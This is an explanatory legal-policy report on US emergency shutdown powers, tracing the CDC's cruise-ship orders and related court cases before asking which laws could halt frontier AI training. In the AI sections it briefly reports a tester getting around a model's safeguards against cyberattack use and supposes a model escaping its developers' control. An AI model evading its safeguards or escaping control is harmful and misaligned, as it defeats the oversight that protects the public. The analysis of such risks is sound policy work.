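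Companies had also helped shape the rules. In a proposal dated 26 April, which the Department of Justice later filed with its appeal, they offered to sail only with crews at least 90% vaccinated and to test unvaccinated crew every three days, in return for simpler rules and a restart by 4 July. They got much of what they asked for over the following weeks, and by July most had bought the testing equipment and signed port agreements. Dropping the rules would have saved them relatively little, and they would still have needed certificates for ships in other states.

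In May, Norwegian's chief executive had blamed the CDC's "disjointed guidelines" for the delay in restarting cruises, a complaint Merryday quoted in his opinion. But on 13 July the company supported the Conditional Sailing Order in a brief to the appeals court and promised to comply with it. Misrahi reports that Norwegian now saw Florida as the main obstacle, because of the state's ban on requiring proof of vaccination.

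Companies accepted the voluntary version of the rules during a new wave of infections, after spending months preparing for the mandatory one, so their high compliance does not show that the CDC had never needed compulsory rules. Several companies had been much less cooperative in spring 2020, when idle ships were expensive to keep safe and the CDC was still working out its guidance.

### Florida's ban on requiring proof of vaccination

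Governor DeSantis's executive order of 2 April 2021 made compliance with the ban a condition of state grants and contracts. The law he signed in May added fines of up to $5,000 per violation, starting on 1 July, for businesses that required customers to show proof of COVID-19 vaccination. For a ship with 2,000 passengers, the fines could reach $10 million on one voyage.

The Department of Justice argued that Florida was causing the harm it was suing over. Ships that skipped the simulated voyage had to verify passengers' vaccinations, and Florida was threatening to fine companies that demanded proof of vaccination. Treffiletti told the court that, because of the fines, at least one cruise line had dropped plans for fully vaccinated voyages and chosen a simulated voyage instead. Merryday answered in a footnote that Florida's law did not necessarily stop passengers from volunteering the information.

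Cruise lines adapted to the ban. Carnival kept at least 95% of its passengers vaccinated but let a few unvaccinated people apply for exemptions. Other companies accepted more unvaccinated passengers but restricted what they could do. On the Freedom of the Seas, unvaccinated passengers could not use the casino, the spa or the indoor pool, and had to sit at the back of the theater. The ban was not an absolute barrier to sailing, as Merryday said, but it prevented companies from requiring every passenger to prove vaccination.

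Norwegian wanted to do that, at least until the end of October 2021. It planned to sail the Norwegian Gem from Miami on 15 August, with more than 1,200 passengers booked. On 13 July, the day it filed its brief supporting the CDC, it sued Scott Rivkees, Florida's surgeon general and the head of the state health department. It argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech and the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states and countries. It also claimed that the Conditional Sailing Order overrode the ban, which became harder to argue ten days later, when the order stopped being binding in Florida.

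Williams granted Norwegian a preliminary injunction on 8 August on the speech and commerce claims. She reasoned that the law restricted speech based on its content, because a business could demand a negative test, other medical records or even a spoken statement that a customer was vaccinated, but not a document proving it. Florida said the law regulated business conduct, namely refusing service to people without the document, and was meant to protect medical privacy and prevent discrimination. Williams found no evidence that either problem existed. She also thought the law did little to prevent discrimination, since companies could still charge unvaccinated passengers for extra tests and keep them out of parts of the ship.

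Florida won on appeal in 2022. Misrahi reports that the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's ban regulated economic conduct, did not implicate freedom of speech, and did not violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The ruling left Florida free to restrict what cruise companies could ask of passengers. The courts never fully decided on appeal what the CDC could require of those companies.

### The extension, the dismissals and the end of the program

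On 25 October 2021 the CDC extended the Conditional Sailing Order, which was due to expire on 1 November, to 15 January 2022. The CDC excluded ships in Florida while the injunction lasted, but invited their operators to keep following the rules voluntarily. The order remained compulsory elsewhere, although executives no longer had to sign statements that exposed them to criminal penalties.

The CDC also changed its justification for the order, partly addressing Merryday's criticism. In the extension notice, it listed 27 states and five territories and found that none was known to run a maritime health program that could replace its own. This was more specific than its earlier claim that states could not control ships that cross borders, but the CDC still did not assess each state separately.

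The CDC was less responsive on procedure. It again claimed good cause to skip notice and comment, citing the Delta variant and the busy winter cruise season. It had asked companies and other interested groups for their views, but received only 15 responses, 11 of them from the cruise industry. Because Delta was new, the claim of an emergency was more plausible than it had been a year earlier. But the original order had always been due to expire on 1 November 2021, so the CDC had had a year to propose a replacement.

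Seven of the 11 cruise respondents said they would not be interested in a future voluntary program, some because they did not know what it would involve. The CDC introduced the program on 15 January 2022 anyway. By the enrollment deadline of 18 February, all the major cruise lines had joined, with 110 ships. The program kept the color code, including gray for ships that opted out, and sorted participating ships by vaccination rate. The top category, the "vaccination standard of excellence," required at least 95% of passengers and crew to be up to date with their shots, including boosters.

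The lawsuit ended soon after the compulsory rules did, since neither side had much left to win. On 18 January the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the CDC's appeal at the agency's request, and on 15 February Merryday dismissed Florida's complaint after the state withdrew it. No court therefore made a final ruling on the Conditional Sailing Order, and the Eleventh Circuit never reviewed Merryday's reasoning. His opinion remains a preliminary decision by one district judge, which other courts can find persuasive but do not have to follow.

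The CDC relaxed the voluntary program in March 2022 and removed its warning against cruise travel on 30 March. It ended the program on 18 July 2022, saying that cruise lines now had the guidance and tools to manage COVID-19 themselves. It also retired the color code, because the ratings only made sense if every line tested people in the same way, and each line could now set its own testing rules.

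## Other federal emergency orders tested in court

No appeals court ruled on Merryday's reading of section 361, but ten weeks after his decision the Supreme Court interpreted the same provision in a case about evictions. Judges have also tested emergency orders under other statutes, including the 2010 suspension of deepwater oil drilling, the earlier industry shutdown most similar to the No Sail Order. Agencies did best when Congress had named the power they were using and they could explain why they needed to use it so widely, while a real emergency helped them less than one might expect.

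### The eviction moratorium

Congress started the eviction moratorium in March 2020 with a 120-day ban on evictions from properties with federal assistance or federally backed loans. After that ban expired in July and Congress did not renew it, the CDC issued its own under section 361, covering all residential property nationwide and carrying criminal penalties. The agency reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to other states and take the virus with them. Congress extended the CDC's order by one month, and the CDC then extended it three more times, to 31 July 2021.

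Landlords' groups won their challenge to the CDC's eviction moratorium in a federal district court in Washington, D.C., in May 2021, but the judge let the moratorium continue during the appeal. The Supreme Court at first declined to intervene. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the moratorium unlawful but preferred to let it run its last few weeks while officials distributed rental assistance. The CDC let it expire, then reimposed it three days later in counties with substantial or high transmission, a category that covered more than 90% of counties by late August. On 26 August, the Supreme Court ended it by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

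The majority read the two sentences of section 361(a) together, much as Merryday had. It reasoned that inspection, fumigation and the other listed measures directly prevent the spread of disease by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself." It found an eviction ban far less direct, because only some evicted tenants would cross a state line and only some of those would be infected. It added that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress would have had to speak clearly to grant so large a power. It pointed to the 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction whom the moratorium protected, the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental aid, and the states' usual role in regulating landlords and tenants. The government could name no limit on its power except that the CDC must find a measure necessary, so the majority asked whether the agency could also order free grocery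 deliveries or free internet service.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the second sentence added to the CDC's powers by letting it act on personal property. He quoted a drafter of the 1944 law, who told Congress that the sentence was meant to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantine. This testimony is good evidence against the majority's reading, and the majority did not answer it. Breyer also noted that health officials had restricted evictions of influenza patients in 1920, and that quarantine, which everyone agreed the statute allowed, arguably restricts people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He objected to the Court deciding the matter on an emergency application, without full briefing or argument. But the majority called the landlords "virtually certain" to win, which leaves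 lower courts little room to adopt his reading.

The ruling is less damaging to a cruise halt than to an eviction ban, because keeping a ship with infected passengers out of port directly isolates a disease, and ships arriving from abroad are a federal responsibility. However, the Supreme Court also observed that regulations under section 361 had mostly quarantined infected people or banned trade in animals that carry disease. A halt that includes ships with no known cases goes further. The cruise suspension was also expensive. CLIA's estimate of its cost in 2020 was about half the sum that the majority treated as a sign of a major question, though the CDC's order caused only part of that cost.

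Congress had extended the CDC's moratorium for a month in a law that cited section 361, but the majority gave the extension no weight. It would probably have given no more weight to the CDC's argument that Congress had ratified the cruise permits by mentioning them in the Alaska law.

### Two rulings on masks, both erased

Mask requirements are closer to the measures listed in section 361 than eviction bans are, but judges disagreed about whether the section authorized them. In February 2021, following an executive order by President Biden, the CDC required travelers to wear masks on planes, trains, buses and ships, and in airports and stations. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of the same Tampa court as Merryday, struck down the requirement nationwide in April 2022. According to WUSF's *Appellate judges say the legal fight over COVID transportation masking is moot* (2023), she rejected the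 argument that it was a sanitation measure. Misrahi explains that Mizelle took "sanitation" to mean actively cleaning something, which a mask does not do. Eleven days later, another judge of the same district court ruled the other way in *Wall v. CDC*, reasoning that masks are sanitation because they promote health by curbing the spread of an airborne virus.

Both readings are defensible. People do call hospital masks sanitary, but most of the other measures in the list, such as fumigation and pest extermination, remove an existing hazard. The disagreement matters for cruises because much of the Conditional Sailing Order, including its rules on ventilation and isolation cabins, could count as sanitation only on the broader reading.

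Neither ruling survived. The CDC had written its mask order to expire when the health secretary's declaration of a public health emergency ended, which happened on 11 May 2023. The Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) points out that the requirement would have lapsed that day even if the CDC had won. Six weeks later the Eleventh Circuit declared the case moot, meaning that no order from the court would make a practical difference to the people suing.

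The challengers argued that the CDC might require masks again. Judge Charles Wilson (2023), writing for the court in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States*, found this speculative. He noted that no government authority had used the 1944 law to require masks for common respiratory illnesses in 79 years, and that the pandemic most often compared with COVID-19 had happened a century earlier. The court vacated Mizelle's judgment, which removed its legal force. In December the Eleventh Circuit (2023) applied the same reasoning to the *Wall* case. That erased a decision for the CDC that had also upheld its testing requirement for air travelers from abroad, according to Law360's *11th Circuit challenge to expired COVID-19 air travel restrictions is moot* (2024).

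When an order ends with the emergency, courts may thus never issue a final ruling on it. The agency avoids a binding defeat, but officials in the next emergency still don't know what the law allows. In the cruise case and the two mask cases, the Eleventh Circuit could have decided what section 361 allows on ships and aircraft, but it did not do so in any of them.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, had separately required masks in many of the same places as the CDC. Its statute lets it issue the regulations and directives it needs to protect transportation security. Misrahi reports that in *Corbett v. TSA* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the TSA's mask directives as a reasonable way to protect the transport system from COVID-19, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The TSA's mask requirement had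 a secure legal basis that the CDC's lacked, because Congress had written the TSA's powers in broader terms.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits and froze applications for others.

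Salazar had a much clearer power to do this than the CDC had over cruise ships. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs offshore drilling, requires the Interior Secretary to make rules for the "suspension or temporary prohibition of any operation or activity" under a lease or permit when there is a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. Judge Martin Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana nevertheless blocked the order on 22 June 2010, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. The plaintiffs were mainly suppliers such as Hornbeck, which ran support vessels for nearly all the operators of the 33 wells. In both this case and Florida's cruise case, businesses or governments that depended on the industry brought the challenge, so the main companies under the order did not have to sue.

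Feldman did not decide whether a six-month halt of the whole industry went beyond the statute. He found it probably arbitrary, because the department had not connected its evidence to such a broad order:

- The safety report behind the order discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet.
- The report concerned one accident and did not analyze the risk from the 33 permitted wells. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion.
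- Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules.
- The report's summary implied that seven engineering experts had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them objected that they had never agreed to a blanket halt, and the draft they saw had proposed a narrower one.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The CDC could have answered that better than the Interior Department did. A blowout on one rig does not cause a blowout on the next, but crew members carried the virus from ship to ship, and many infected people had no symptoms for an inspector to notice, so the CDC had reasons to stop ships as a class. Its threshold of 250 people would still have been harder to defend under Feldman's approach, because the agency's own evidence did little to support it.

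The government also told Feldman that the spill had tied up so many of its resources that it could not handle another. He called this "a disturbing admission," but it is a good argument for a temporary halt, because the harm from a second accident depends partly on whether responders are available. The CDC made a similar argument after the quarantines of early 2020. Feldman's objection has more force against a long halt, since a government can hire people and buy equipment in six months.

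### How the government replaced the order it had lost

Little drilling seems to have resumed after the injunction. On the day of the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Six days later, one of his officials repeated this to oil industry representatives, one of whom took it as a signal not to spend money on resuming work. In July, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the injunction but invited the government to ask again if any deepwater rig was about to start drilling.

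Salazar replaced the moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after losing in court. The Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* emphasized that the new order depended on a rig's equipment rather than water depth. This changed little in practice, because the new order covered floating rigs, and any rig in more than 500 feet of water has to float. In a later appeals court opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Southwick (2013) described the new order as the same "in scope and substance," with fuller reasons and more evidence.

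Doremus (2010) argued in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* that the courts had been wrong to block the May order and that the July one should survive in any case. The courts never settled whether she was right about the July order, because Salazar lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early. In the memorandum ending the suspension, the Interior Department set conditions that operators had to meet before it would approve any of the affected wells. The CDC made the same kind of change when it replaced the No Sail Order with permits.

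Feldman thought the department had defied him, so he held it in contempt of court and later approved about $530,000 in legal fees and costs for the companies. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in April 2013. Southwick accepted that officials had been determined to restore the moratorium from the moment they lost, but reasoned that the injunction only stopped them from enforcing the May order, not from issuing a new one.

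An agency that loses because its reasons were poor can therefore try again with better ones, and in this case the agency did so in less than three weeks. The CDC could likewise have answered some of Merryday's objections by taking comments and examining what each state was doing about cruise ships. But a better explanation would not have given it a power that he thought Congress had withheld.

### The grounding of aircraft in 2001

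The government had once treated every airplane as dangerous because a few were. On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide and told the about 4,500 civil aircraft already in the air to land at the nearest suitable airport. Airlines began carrying passengers again on 13 September, under new security rules.

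The grounding stopped more traffic, and more suddenly, than the cruise or drilling orders, yet it led to no comparable court battle over the government's authority. Federal law puts the FAA in charge of how aircraft use the national airspace and lets the agency's head issue immediate orders, without notice, in an emergency that affects air safety. The government therefore did not have to liken the grounding to fumigation, one of the measures listed in the public health law behind the CDC's cruise orders.

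The grounding was also brief, so a lawsuit filed that afternoon would probably have become moot before a judge could hear it. Within two weeks, Congress removed much of the airlines' reason to complain by giving them $5 billion in compensation and offering up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, whereas the big cruise companies had to borrow privately.

On the morning of September 11, 2001, officials did not know whether other flights carried hijackers, and they could not search planes in the air. This justified grounding all flights for two days, but it would have been a poor reason to ground them for two months, because by then airports could screen passengers and search aircraft. The legal case for the No Sail Order weakened similarly as the CDC became better able to tell safe ships from dangerous ones.

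### How the Supreme Court has since treated broad readings of old laws

Three later decisions have made it harder for agencies to find large powers in old or general language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court considered a provision that lets the Environmental Protection Agency base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction." It held that those words did not let the agency move the country's electricity supply away from coal, because a merely plausible reading of the text will not support an extraordinary power. The Court had applied the same idea before, including in the eviction case, but this was the first majority opinion to call it the major questions doctrine.

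*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old rule that judges accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. This changes less for section 361 than for many other laws, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to the CDC in the eviction case. Congress can still leave choices to an agency, as it did in section 361, but courts will decide the limits of that discretion.

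The most recent of the three, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other steps. On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that it does not authorize tariffs. They noted that the law lists nine things a president may do, that taxing is not among them, and that no earlier president had found a power to raise revenue in it. Merryday had drawn similar conclusions from the list in section 361 and from the CDC's lack of precedents.

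The six disagreed about whether to also rely on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, did so and wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough and did not join that part. The point about emergencies still rests on more than three votes because, as Roberts pointed out, the Court had already rejected a similar argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when the government tried to cancel student debt under an emergency law.

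It is less clear how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs, which matters for foreign-flagged ships. Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have made an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected one for tariffs, but mainly because the Constitution gives only Congress the power to impose them, and he left open whether an exception might apply to other powers. Courts could therefore be more sympathetic to a future quarantine of ships from abroad than they were to the eviction ban.

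The Supreme Court contrasted tariffs with measures that the 1977 law does name, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. Officials have a stronger legal case for stopping an activity when Congress has expressly authorized them to stop it, as it did for offshore drilling but not in Section 361(a).

### Proposals to rewrite the CDC's powers

In 2022, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, recommended that Congress amend section 361. According to Misrahi's summary, the amended section would expressly allow the CDC to regulate travel between states and from abroad, require masks, restrict large gatherings and limit how many people may occupy a place. It would still end with a general phrase about "other necessary powers," and lawyers could again dispute what that phrase covers.

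Under the proposal, the CDC could take such steps without assessing individual risks only if the health secretary had determined that a public health emergency exists, that traditional measures such as inspection and quarantine would not work, and that state, local and tribal rules are insufficient. The CDC could probably have met these conditions for cruise ships in March 2020, but less easily by that autumn, when regular testing and quarantine of crews were working on the ships still in US waters. The National Academies also wanted the CDC to write standards and procedures for broad orders, whether or not Congress acted.

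Giving the CDC emergency powers like the TSA's, as Misrahi suggests, would address procedure as well as authority. The TSA can issue an urgent rule or directive without asking for public comment. Airlines and airports must maintain approved security programs, which the TSA can order them to amend, and an operator that cannot carry out a directive may propose an alternative. Cruise companies could maintain health plans on the same terms, so that in an outbreak the CDC could amend plans it already knew instead of reviewing dozens of new ones, as it had to in 2020. The TSA model survived a court challenge over COVID-19 measures in *Corbett*.

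Other changes would not need Congress. Misrahi suggests that the CDC define "inspection" and "sanitation" by regulation to include laboratory testing equipment and the air pressure in isolation cabins. After *Loper Bright*, courts would give such definitions less weight, because a judge who agreed with Mizelle about "sanitation" would not have to accept the CDC's view.

Reviving the bill of health, the old document on a ship's sanitary condition, would let the CDC rely on section 366 instead. A related section covers aircraft. The CDC could accept signed statements from the companies rather than a paper signed by a consul abroad, and it could limit the requirement to declared emergencies. Misrahi acknowledges that the International Health Regulations are an obstacle, because they restrict the health documents that countries may demand from ships. The Supreme Court's recent decisions are another,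 because judges have become suspicious of agencies that claim large powers under long-unused provisions. The plan would be legally safest for modest requirements, such as testing and reporting before arrival, and riskiest as a basis for stopping the whole industry again.

When Misrahi's article appeared in 2023, neither Congress nor the CDC had adopted any of these proposals.

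## What law could halt frontier AI training in the United States

Section 361 was a shaky basis for stopping the cruise industry, but in it Congress had at least specified the danger, the officials in charge and some of the measures they could take. Congress has specified none of these for frontier AI training, the long computing runs in which a few companies produce the most capable AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found no federal regime for halting AI systems. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures, but do not give anyone the power to stop a system. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. But the order expressly did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing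 them.

A president who wanted to halt training would therefore have to adapt a law written for another purpose. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that could support tracking and licensing these models. They considered export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act among the most promising, but thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that no agency could impose "upstream restrictions" on frontier AI unless Congress explicitly gave it the power. Nine months later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models offline.

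### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government said a tester had found a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known. It then trained a filter to block the method, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Tom's Hardware reported.

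The federal action against Anthropic came closer to a No Sail Order than any other against an AI company, but it stopped people from using two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a license for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies at once, without public comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

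Someone who only uses a model probably does not receive an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce has usually counted only a transfer of the technology itself as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. However, the rules do not treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

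Domestic training is even further from an export. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff sends nothing abroad and reveals nothing to a foreigner. Commerce could restrict access to the weights, which would keep many foreign researchers from working with them. Rozenshtein considers this restriction the cleanest fit with export law. It could badly disrupt a company that depends on foreign talent, but the rest of the staff could continue to train models.

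Export control law does have one advantage over section 361. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger could not object to a lack of public comment or to poor reasoning, the grounds that helped Florida. It would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can now seek dismissal with the same argument that ended the mask cases.

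### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes a president to prohibit certain transactions, though the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The transactions must also involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

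Both conditions are hard to meet for domestic training. The theft of a model by foreign spies would be a foreign threat, but a model trained in California escaping its developers' control would be a domestic one. To show a foreign interest, the government could point to investors such as Japan's SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI. A challenger would answer that most large American companies have foreign shareholders, so on this reading a president could close nearly any of them. The CDC's lawyers had the same problem when they could name almost no limit on section 361.

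Harvard Law Review considered the act an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Anthropic, partly because Congress has barred presidents from using it against trade in "informational materials." That limit would matter less for a training halt, because it protects information that crosses borders. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) dismissed using the act to require government testing of new models as a stretch that courts would probably reject. The act would be more useful against foreign involvement in training. For instance, a president could try to stop particular foreign companies from financing training or renting American data centers.

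### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering domestic training because it requires no foreign connection. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president considers necessary to promote national defense. A president could argue that this power covers chips, data centers and electricity, and use it to direct them away from large training runs.

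The precedents for such orders are old. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since. During the Second World War, the War Production Board used similar powers to close gold mines it considered nonessential, to free miners and equipment for more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

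But the board closed the gold mines to free their resources for other uses, whereas an AI halt would aim to keep anyone from using chips for large training runs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* interprets the Defense Production Act as a law for securing supplies. The text supports this reading, because a president may control the general civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A belief that AI is dangerous does not show that the military is short of chips. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center notes that the act's broad definition of "national defense" includes homeland security. The government could stress that definition, but it would still have to make those findings.

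So far the government has threatened to use the act to expand its use of AI, not to limit AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply its models without its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In 2023 President Biden used a different part of the act to order companies to report on their training runs, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The power to collect such information could help the government learn which runs to stop, though Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets officials demand the models themselves. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any later use would depend on renewal.

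### Emergency communications powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a war or other national emergency. After proclaiming a war or the threat of one, the president may also close facilities for "wire communication." This second power applies inside the country, and every large data center has cables running into it.

However, wire communication means transmitting messages, while training is mostly calculation inside a building. Cutting the outside cables would stop customers from using a model, but a training run could continue if its data were already on site. A challenger would add that Congress wrote the wire power in 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind. After the Supreme Court's rulings on evictions and tariffs, the challenger would argue, that makes it a poor source of authority over a new industry. Ball and Frazier dismissed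 this act along with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Would a halt burden speech?

Cruise companies could not argue that sailing was expression, and Norwegian's speech claim concerned only proof of vaccination. AI developers have a better speech claim, because their models produce words and the developers choose the training data and how a model should respond. If those are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, a halt would prevent speech before it exists. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about which posts to show on social media are protected expression, but several justices were skeptical about how far that principle goes.

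The government would answer that training is an industrial process and that its concern is what a model can do, not the opinions in its answers. Under a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, the government may restrict partly expressive conduct for an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it burdens speech no more than necessary. A limit on the amount of computing used in training fits this test fairly well, because it applies equally to every model whatever its content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a similar test to uphold a law that would ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. But the justices relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and a halt on American companies would need a different justification.

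Licensing also raises a free speech problem. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption code violated the right to free speech because officials could refuse or delay licenses without clear standards or deadlines. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but an AI licensing law would be safer if it set clear standards and deadlines.

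A halt that also covered research would be even harder to defend. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on preserving governments' ability to restrain AI, describes a ban on training above a set amount of computing. It also describes restrictions on research that would undermine the ban, such as work on more capable models or on spreading training across many sites. A rule against publishing such findings would directly restrict scientific speech. Courts might therefore uphold the limit on computing but strike down the research restrictions meant to keep it effective.

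### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law about AI training itself. The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive tasks or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

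The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The largest models had probably passed that level by 2023. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution.

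If ending the pause depended on a new department, the law would repeat a weakness of the Conditional Sailing Order, under which ships stayed idle for months while the CDC wrote its instructions. Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by obstructing either step.

A separate provision would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," including for use inside a company. The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, current models can already automate research and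 hack into computers, another listed trait. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The first objection is persuasive. If companies are forbidden to possess even their current models, a pause on building new ones adds little. The wording could also be challenged in court, because a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. A company cannot be sure which abilities "could lead to" superintelligence, though it can count computing operations in advance.

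Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, made a different criticism in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill's supporters include some employees of AI companies. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe." Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI.

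### A standby power and the European model

A narrower proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House in July. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. As with the aviation agency's power to ground aircraft, nothing would stop until an official gave an order. But the bill targets serious incidents with particular systems, so it would be an awkward basis for halting training across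 the industry.

The European Union already has a comparable power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the company and may accept binding commitments instead. A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," which places additional duties on its provider.

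The Commission thus has express authority to take a model off the European market, and no American agency has the same authority in the United States. But the AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model's release, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to stop a training run. It could make training less worthwhile by barring the resulting model from a large market. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe and Asia, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified when a system could resume.

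### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

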